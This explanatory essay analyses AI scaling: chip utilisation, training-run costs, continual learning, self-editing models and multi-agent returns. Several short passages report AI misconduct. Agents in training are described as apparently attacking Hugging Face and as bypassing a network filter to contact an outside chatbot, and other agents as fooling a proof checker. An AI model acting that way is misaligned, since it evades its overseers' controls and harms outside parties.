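An H100 can do about 300 eight-bit multiplications in the time it takes to move one number to or from its memory, so it needs blocks about 900 wide to stay busy. With blocks half as wide, it would sit idle half the time. Rubin can do more arithmetic in the time it takes to move a byte, so it needs blocks about 1,350 wide. The links between chips are slower than memory, so they can also leave chips idle when blocks are too small.

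Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs to find where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Hardware | Size of run at which chips start to idle |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2×10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 10²⁹ |
| The same, with fast links between all chips | 4×10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5×10³¹ |

The gigawatt run falls almost exactly on the first row, so it should be possible without much waste. NVIDIA's newer racks join 72 chips with fast links instead of eight, a step towards the third row. A run can still grow past these points, but each added chip contributes less. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, so unless chips become far cheaper, developers will run out of money before they get near the latency wall.

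### Who would pay for one

Suppose the site's 400,000 chips cost $50,000 each and account for half the cost of the site, which is then $40 billion. If the site lasts five years, using it for four months costs about $2.7 billion, and electricity adds a few hundred million. The total is about six times the roughly $500 million that Grok 4 cost to train. Someone also has to raise the $40 billion first, though the owner can use the site for other work after the run.

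In 2023 Cannell doubted that anyone would soon spend $100 billion on a training run. He calculated that a one-month run at that price would need about 50 million high-end chips and tens of gigawatts, when NVIDIA was shipping well under a million such chips a year. He had first written that spending that much was not an option, but changed this to "unlikely anytime soon" after another commenter pointed out that it was only about a third of Google's annual revenue.

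His arithmetic was correct, but the price has since fallen a lot. Fifty million H100s at 30% utilization would do about 8×10²⁸ FLOP of eight-bit arithmetic in a month. Three or four of the gigawatt sites could do that in four months, using roughly $11 billion of computing time. He also thought 10²⁷ FLOP wasn't feasible any time soon, but Astra seems to have passed that about three years later.

Developers could probably afford to spend far more on a single run than they do. Epoch AI reports that rising revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has grown only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Spending on single runs seems to have lagged mainly because developers found better uses for the chips.

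People usually cite GPT-4.5 as evidence that giant training runs disappoint. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and had withdrawn it by July. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) describes the model's release and withdrawal without naming it. He worked on Microsoft's training clusters at the time and now works for VAST, a technology vendor. Training at that scale meant using chips almost straight off the production line, with specialists on duty day and night to deal with faults nobody had seen before. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, its main model then. Lockwood infers that one copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips instead of eight. His estimate assumes that OpenAI had the same profit margin on both models. The price of output was only ten times higher, which would suggest 80 chips.

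Lockwood concludes that the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data, failed at this point. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, disagrees. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so differences in method should hardly affect a comparison between them. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, scored about as well as the trend across these models predicts, or slightly better. So it may have been as good as people should have expected and still not worth the price.

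GPT-4.5's large training run was poor value because a cheaper method had just appeared. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, used to take about 100 times as much computation as all the later stages of training. Around September 2024, developers learned to get much more from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the effect with round numbers. A developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the later stages could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the later stages.

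Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI could have applied the new method to a larger model, but with competitors close behind, it didn't have time to prepare the additional experiments and practice tasks this would have needed. Total research spending still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

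Grok 4 fits the same account. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that it didn't seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some people suspect it lacked the other companies' improvements in method. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a developer wants to be sure the algorithm is right before committing to a large run.

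The saving could last only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the bill. One estimate is that the computation used for it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $2 billion in a year, and any further growth would then increase the total bill. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. On the rough figures here, Astra used about eight times as much as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI attributes its abilities to work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Lockwood's claim that better models no longer need bigger supercomputers looks weaker since Astra, though he may be right that size alone was a poor investment in 2024.

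A run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning would get fewer FLOP from the same site in four months than the 2.2×10²⁸ calculated above. The model has to write out its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle, just as answering users does.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons, not for lack of hardware. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. *GPT 6*, an online page that tracks the model, dates the pause from 14 to 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training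 again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the date of its next large run depends on safety work as well as on chips.

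## What continuous learning would add

However large a training run is, it ends, and after that the model's weights usually stay as they are. A model that gives a lawyer a bad answer on Monday has exactly the same weights on Tuesday. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test that more than 50 professionals helped to write, describes learning on the job as a repeated update:

(new weights, new notes) = update(old weights, old notes, recent experience)

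In most products today, only the notes change. These are everything the system stores outside the model, such as saved memories, written procedures and files it can search (a method called retrieval). Software copies the relevant parts into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. The context works well as a short-term memory, and a model often improves during a session, but only what went into the notes remains when the session ends.

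In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) argues that this is why language models are so hard to use as employees. He compares teaching them to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil make one attempt, then giving the next pupil written instructions about what went wrong, and says no instructions would be good enough. He also complains that a coding assistant often undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing its session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

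Notes do help, though. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested the model Mistral Large on 97 tasks. It succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, and in 10.3% or 17.0% with one, depending on what the memory stored. The higher-scoring of these two memories was less dependable, keeping 65% of the solutions it had already found, against 88% for the other. When Mistral Large read notes that another model, Sonnet, had built up, it succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, so experience can pass between models as plain text.

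The *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each made of five assignments in one job. In one task, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes notices for customers. A system must pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on what it learned earlier. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in its Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, with one retry after feedback.

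A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the tasks, almost the same as Opus 5's result. Opus 5 may still have learned, because the assignments get harder as they go and learning could have offset that. We can therefore infer little about learning from a single completion rate.

### Why developers freeze the weights

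Part of the reason is administrative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model collects benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the results may no longer hold. The paper considers this a bigger obstacle than the cost of computation. A malicious user could also teach a shared model something harmful, which it would then pass on to everyone else.

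A copy that learned from everything it read would also need about three times as much computation, because running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token and training takes about six. Copies with their own weights would lose much of the efficiency of sharing one set.

The oldest difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Researchers described it in neural networks in 1989. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to produce it:

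output = *a* × first input + *b* × second input

Suppose task A teaches the model that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2, and it settles on *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Task B then teaches it that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Only *a* affects that answer, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* unchanged. The model now gets task B right but answers 4 on task A. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would solve both tasks, but nothing in task B's examples indicates that *b* should change.

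Large models have far more capacity, but each weight still contributes to many skills. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the more an update changes the model, the more it damages existing skills. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, which takes extra computation, by penalising changes to important weights, which makes new things harder to learn, or by adding separate weights for new knowledge, which makes the model bigger.

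The same paper notes that models learn to recite a new fact more easily than they learn to apply it, and reports that varied examples help them answer unfamiliar questions more than repetition does.

### A million years of experience in one year

If developers solved these problems, the gain might be very large. Patel thinks an AI that could learn on the job might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without any further progress in algorithms. One copy could learn accounting while another learned surgery, and the copies could merge what they had learned. People can't merge their knowledge this way, so each new surgeon has to start almost from the beginning.

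Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a similar idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. When Patel put the merging argument to him, Sutskever was more reserved. He expected rapid economic growth but found the pace hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

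*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives another reason to want this kind of learning. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They think imitation alone probably can't take AI beyond people in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They want agents to have long streams of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of short conversations. Silver has since started Ineffable Intelligence, which uses no human data in training, according to its investor Sequoia Capital's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

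The amount of experience could certainly be enormous. A million copies working for a year gather a million years of it. If each copy reads and writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, together they produce about 1,600 trillion tokens, three times the estimated size of the indexed web. Training a model with a trillion weights on all of that would take

6 × 10¹² weights × 1.6×10¹⁵ tokens ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP

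The one-gigawatt site could do this in about two months, so the computation is affordable.

Much of the experience may add little, because a million copies answering customers' emails will mostly see the same complaints. Some of what the copies learn may also be lost when it is combined.

| Share of each copy's year that is new | Share that survives merging | Years of distinct, lasting experience |
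|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 10 |

A human career lasts about 40 years, so the pool has to be very repetitive before it holds less than one career's worth of new experience. But the share of experience that is new probably shrinks as the pool grows, rather than staying fixed, because surprises get rarer. The number of different words in a growing collection of books rises roughly with the square root of its length. If useful lessons follow the same pattern, a million times as much experience brings only a thousand times as many lessons.

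Pooling experience helps most with rare events. Suppose a complication comes up once in 10,000 years of medical practice. One doctor has a 0.4% chance of seeing it in a career, while a million copies of an AI would see about 100 cases a year. They could compare treatments that no hospital has enough patients to compare.

Merging what the copies learn could fail in several ways. Averaging works well when all the copies are trying to learn the same thing, because their random errors cancel. But if one client likes long reports and another likes short ones, the average suits neither, so the system has to remember which lesson applies to which client. Many companies would also refuse to let lessons from their files reach a competitor. Finally, a million copies working for one year each can't replace experience of a long sequence of events, because none of them will have seen how a bridge ages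 over thirty years.

Patel's argument is therefore strongest on breadth. A merged system might do nearly every job as well as an experienced worker, which no person can. To count as far above human level, it would also have to beat large groups of experts, who already pool their experience through books, journals and colleagues. Unlike those groups, it could connect facts from fields whose experts never meet, and it would not lose knowledge when workers retire, but neither advantage guarantees better ideas.

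### Methods that change the weights

Researchers have several ways to update a model without ruining its existing abilities. One is self-distillation, in which the developer saves a copy of the model, then trains the original on new material while pulling its predictions towards the copy's so that it doesn't drift far from what it already knew.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions raised the model's finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

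The ranking changed when the model had to correct outdated facts. The researchers used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that had not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, so the pull towards old beliefs damaged what the model had known. Reinforcement learning did better and avoided this damage. But it got worse at predicting whether a company's shares would rise in the month after its annual report, because most of the rewards depended on luck. A larger model might do better, but the results suggest that no single rule for updating weights suits every kind of change.

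Test-time training makes a more temporary change. The system turns its input text into a practice exercise, adjusts some weights to do better on it, and then answers. The version in this comparison resets the weights before the next input, which protects old knowledge but also discards what the system just learned. On the share-price task, the method never clearly outperformed the untrained model. Test-time training contributes to continuous learning only if the system keeps the useful changes.

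Google has proposed a way to keep them. In November 2025 its researchers published Nested Learning, which treats a model as a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds. In October 2026 two of them, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, described a schedule for moving knowledge from the fast blocks to the slow ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* sets out the steps:

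1. While "awake", the model works as usual and holds new information in its fast blocks.
2. It then stops taking input and "sleeps". It opens small sets of unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast blocks hold, so new facts don't overwrite old ones. The temporary weights then reset for reuse.
3. Still asleep, it "dreams". It generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them, and trains on the ones that pass.

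In one test, the model learned to translate a series of languages it had never seen, with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas ordinary training caused forgetting. Continuous learning needs this kind of result, but learning a few languages is a much smaller test than years of daily work. The model's design is fixed, so it would presumably run out of unused weights at some point, and people still set the rules for training.

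A simpler approach is to turn new facts into training material. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech tested this with invented events from 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen. Their method, Synapse, uses a second language model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events. After training on this material, Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternative methods. It was less reliable on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up still worked better.

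*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues, claims that a model can improve itself by editing its own weights. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers on maths problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could propose an edit, run itself up to 20 times to test it, and then submit or withdraw it, according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

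The average gain was only about 1.4 points per session, because eight sessions produced just three submitted edits, with gains of 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that gains can build on one another, which continuous learning depends on. As of late November, nobody seemed to have repeated the result.

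Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that Astra was fixing a known bug in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had covered similar experiments done by people.

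None of these results shows a system getting steadily better through months of ordinary work. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. An *AI 2027* co-author gave the end of 2028 instead, because he expected AI to speed up the research. In December 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that he expected companies to release partial versions of this ability first, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He therefore doubted that the first company to make progress would leave the others behind.

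### How much a machine learns from each example

People seem to learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, or roughly 300 million tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of Grok 4's size would use 40 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since people also learn by seeing and touching, and no person knows as many languages and subjects as a large model. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

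Developers partly hide models' inability to learn on the job by paying for practice in advance. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a forum copy of the December essay, describes the companies that build exercises to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. People don't have to practice with every program they might one day need. Patel argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

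A machine that needs more examples than a person could make up for it by running many copies. If it needs 1,000 times as many, a million copies working for a year would give it the equivalent of 1,000 years of human experience, before any allowance for repetition. If it needs 100,000 times as many, it would get ten years' worth. But this works only for jobs that a great many copies can do at once, such as customer service. It would help much less with running a space agency, because there are only a few of them. It also wouldn't help with learning a new employer's habits, which each copy has to pick up from a handful of remarks.

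Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's first essay that the largest training runs already use far more computation than a human lifetime does. If a machine could learn as much from each example as a person does, using the same amount of computation, it would be vastly superhuman almost at once. So machines will either keep learning less from each example or need more computation to learn as much. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to automate AI research before machines match the best human learners, using a lot of computation and many practice tasks to make up the difference.

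Reinforcement learning has a related weakness. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it extracts very little information from each unit of computation. If a model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded, the most it can learn from the result, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is its chance of success. At 50% this comes to one bit. At 1% it is only 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and the failure is no surprise. An attempt may take 100,000 tokens. When a model learns from human text instead, it finds out the right answer after every token, so if each one reveals even a single bit, the same number of tokens supplies 100,000 bits. Longer tasks make the comparison worse, because a project that takes ten times as many tokens still ends in one pass or fail.

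The calculation makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is, since some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a text concerns which of several equally good words the writer chose, while the result of an attempt bears directly on what the developer wants. Feedback can also contain more than a single pass or fail. The *Continual Learning Exam* has about 27 pass-or-fail criteria per assignment, so a learner that saw every result could get up to about 27 bits from one attempt, though learners taking the exam see only which broad category went wrong. A colleague who explains a mistake provides even more information. People also work out which step caused a failure, and machines could learn more from each attempt by doing the same.

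### Work that nobody can check

All this assumes there is a way to tell success from failure. A human judge can do it, but Silver and Sutton think that relying on one usually limits how good the agent can get, because the agent can't discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the world instead. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can still supply such rewards by reporting what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

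Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment similar to Lerchner's library of pre-Newtonian texts. An agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such explanations by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect an agent that runs experiments to do the same.

Measured rewards can be slow, noisy or misleading. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels, but one agent's effect on those levels would take years to detect, if anyone could detect it at all. Patel points out that feedback is slow even in office work, where a model given a two-hour task has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

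Random noise slows learning without stopping it. If a model succeeds half the time and the judge is always right, each attempt yields one bit of information. If the judge is wrong at random 20% of the time, this falls to 0.28 bits, and at 40% it falls to 0.03. At the 40% error rate, a learner needs about 34 times as many attempts as with a perfect judge, which a large number of copies could supply. A single small model without those copies can lose accuracy, as the drop on share prices shows.

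Consistent errors are worse, because extra attempts don't cancel them out. If an AI tutor is rewarded for exam results, it may learn to drill pupils on likely questions, much as the agents described earlier learned to fool a proof checker. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust what counts as success as they notice such problems. That may work for a fitness assistant, but it is harder in research, because a wrong theory can look right to everyone for decades.

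Greenblatt thinks machines are worse than people at two skills, learning from few examples and judging their own work. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, and machines could do the same once their judgments of their own work stay accurate when used as a training signal. He sees the gap in both skills as a matter of degree and thinks machines are improving at both.

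Byrnes is more pessimistic about language models. One proposal is to run a million copies of a model for a week, then train the next model on what they produce. If the model simply learns to predict its own output, it doesn't improve, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. If the copies are set to favour their most likely words, as they often are, repeated training makes the model more and more confident in what it would have said anyway.

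A better version would let each copy think for a while and then keep only its conclusions. Byrnes grants that this might work a little, but expects mistakes to build up. The model would learn some wrong conclusions and use them to reach others. If 5% of its stored conclusions are wrong and each new one depends on ten of them, about 40% of the new ones rest on at least one error. He thinks the model would eventually get worse if it kept doing this, and that it couldn't invent a subject like mathematics from nothing, which people did without any machine to check their proofs.

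His critics answer that nobody would train on raw logs, just as nobody would train a scientist by handing a schoolchild the notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists turn notebooks into papers, papers into reviews and reviews into textbooks, and discard most of the errors along the way. Copies that ran experiments and had people or other copies review their results could do the same. This seems a fair reply for programming and much of engineering, where a wrong conclusion soon breaks something. In fields where errors stay hidden for years, the copies would need better judgement than the people whose textbooks they learned from, and pooling more experience wouldn't give them that.

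## How much capability extra computing power buys

Better chips, cheaper chips and larger training runs all increase the computation developers can use to train a system, run it or let it learn from experience. Whether that takes AI far above human level depends on how much ability each extra unit adds.

In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes and found that their error fell smoothly as the computation grew. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. Error here means how badly a model predicts the next token, so it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. The team's result was roughly

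error = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%.

| Computation multiplied by | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 44 (a gigawatt run compared with Grok 4's) | 83% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 10²³ (Forethought's estimate of the room left on Earth) | 7% |

Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that needing a million times the computation to halve the error was "pretty extreme". Developers have halved it once, but he thinks a second halving would be very hard and a third probably impossible. The last row of the table extrapolates the law far beyond the range anyone has tested. The curve must also flatten eventually, because no amount of computation can reveal which word a stranger will write after "my favourite colour is".

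### Why a small fall in error can matter

A large change in one skill may barely change the average error over all text. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that can't add spreads its guesses evenly over 100 numbers. Its error on each answer is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which adds only 0.0066 bits per token to the average. If the total error is 1 bit per token, learning to add perfectly reduces it by less than 1%. An 11% fall could include about 16 improvements of that size.

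Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its developers had not specifically trained it to do so. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote soon after GPT-3's release, says that the usual error scores would not have led anyone to expect this. It suggests that a network first learns shortcuts, such as memorising common sums, but that with enough varied examples, memorising them all takes more room than learning arithmetic, so training eventually favours real arithmetic.

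But the 11% could also come from improvements nobody needs, such as better guesses at whether a writer prefers "big" or "large". Some apparent leaps are steady improvements that look like sudden new abilities because of the way people score tests. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 11%, while one that gets each right 95% of the time scores 60%.

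A scaling law for error doesn't give a scaling law for ability. Genewein and colleagues think either of two relationships between computation and ability could hold, or anything in between. In the first, each new ability takes a fixed multiple of the computation the last one took, so exponential growth in computing power brings only steady progress. In the second, ability rises in proportion to computation, so ability grows exponentially too.

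### A larger model

Scaling laws most directly describe the use of computing power to train larger models on more data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that this approach will stop working soon. Some leading researchers still consider it a dead end for reaching human-level AI. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said that scaling up language models would not get there, and Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", with bigger computers.

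In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord objects that steady gains have come from exponentially growing inputs, which can't continue forever, and that this growth may be hiding basic faults in how the models learn. He thinks adding chips is becoming less effective for pre-training. The scaling law could still hold even if he is right. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the error falls 11% a year. Once budgets stop growing, the same improvement takes longer.

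### Longer reasoning

A developer can also spend computation each time a model answers. Ord argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from this, and that reinforcement learning turns extra computation into ability much less efficiently than longer reasoning or pre-training does. An answer can cost far more than the task justifies. Ord told 80,000 Hours about an expensive attempt by a preview version of OpenAI's o3 at a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5.

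*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures how much four agent systems improve on four benchmarks as their budgets grow from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates the results in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The baseline is to make many independent attempts and keep the best. This gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a batch of 100 attempts is ten times as likely as a batch of ten to contain the best of all 110.

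With small budgets, several systems gained more from one long session than they would have from new sessions, presumably because they could build on their earlier work. With larger budgets, starting new sessions would have worked better than extending old ones. More tokens helped throughout the range, but each further gain required multiplying the number of tokens by a larger factor.

These ratings compare a system only with itself or other systems, so they don't measure how good the work is. The best of 1,000 dull poems will usually beat the best of ten, but it may still be dull. Somebody also has to recognise the best one. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, already argued that longer reasoning would help some fields much more than others.

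### More copies

Copies that work separately help most when someone can check their answers. If each copy has a chance *p* of solving a problem and *n* copies try independently,

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one copy of a model has a 0.1% chance of finding an answer, at least one of a thousand copies will find it 63% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 will find it more than 99% of the time. A large group can therefore find answers that one copy almost never would, but adding copies doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer.

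Real groups of agents reach diminishing returns quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. Splitting the agents into teams whose members worked together delayed the levelling-off. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one added 1.27% to the score with teams and 0.64% without. Teams of a fairly small model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost.

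In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), better coordination let four agents match the score of eight on a programming test with about half the tokens. But scores stopped improving after eight agents, perhaps because the underlying model couldn't solve the remaining problems. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), accuracy in debates between agents rose up to four agents and then fell. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) attributes such declines to the work of coordination.

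Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula that statisticians apply to surveys of people who influence one another:

effective team size = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, thirty agents count as fewer than two independent ones, and even a million can't count as more than two. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies produced no more variety than a single agent. Mixing models from different developers helped, but changing how the agents communicated didn't. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also finds that mixed groups level off later as agents are added, but that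 only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped.

This evidence is weaker for the largest systems than it looks. Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly tested small models on quiz questions, which leave little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups and found that coordination can help or harm, depending on how well it suits the task. Most models had also never been trained to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared goals.

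The best-known result from that work concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved it. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. But *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents around and passed insights between groups. OpenAI didn't try a single agent for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much using many agents helped. The same paper cites a more controlled test by Anthropic, in which teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns.

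Ord has tried to put a number on those returns. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises his essay "Swarm Scaling", which treats a group of agents as another way to spend tokens. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent did to get the same result. Each therefore used half as many, and since they worked at the same time, the job could take half as long. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens for a single agent. If that ratio held for larger groups, the returns would look like this:

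| Number of agents | Worth how many times one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 |
| 1 million | about 700 to 16,000 |

A thousand agents could do a year of one agent's work in 3 to 14 days, but they would use 8 to 37 times as many tokens. The last row goes far beyond any experiment.

Ord had hoped for a lower ratio, because it would have made runaway progress in AI research less likely. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that one well-known model of such progress assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers, while a newer model assumes 2.6 times the rate of improvement. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents added a fixed number of points to the score at best, and often less. He concludes that adding agents mainly solves problems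 faster and does little for problems that were too hard before.

Ord and Naam disagree less than they seem to, because Ord counts tokens and Naam counts points. A single agent gains at most a roughly fixed number of points each time its tokens increase tenfold. If ten agents are worth as much as one agent with four times the tokens, they gain about 60% of those points, which fits both accounts. How much research a point is worth remains uncertain.

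Naam's evidence from real research is discouraging. At OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, but each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. Experiments also need chips and people, though, so a shortage of either could explain much of the gap.

### How far machines went in board games

Board games are the clearest case of extra computation taking machines far past people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. A person playing ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

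Programs have kept improving since then. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2,882, in 2014. Lists on which chess programs play one another put Stockfish at roughly 3,650. On the Elo scale,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

so a player 768 points behind should score about 1.2 points in 100 games, or two or three draws. The comparison is rough because the programs and the people have separate rating pools, but nobody seriously disputes the direction.

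Thinking time matters as well as training. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, reports a rating of 3,055 for the program's neural network when it chose moves without looking ahead. With five seconds a move to search possible continuations, the program was rated 5,185.

Andy Jones measured these effects more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has the same rules at any size, and on small boards researchers already knew what perfect play looked like. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that:

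- once a program had begun to improve, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, until it neared perfect play and the gains stopped
- a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games
- each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven
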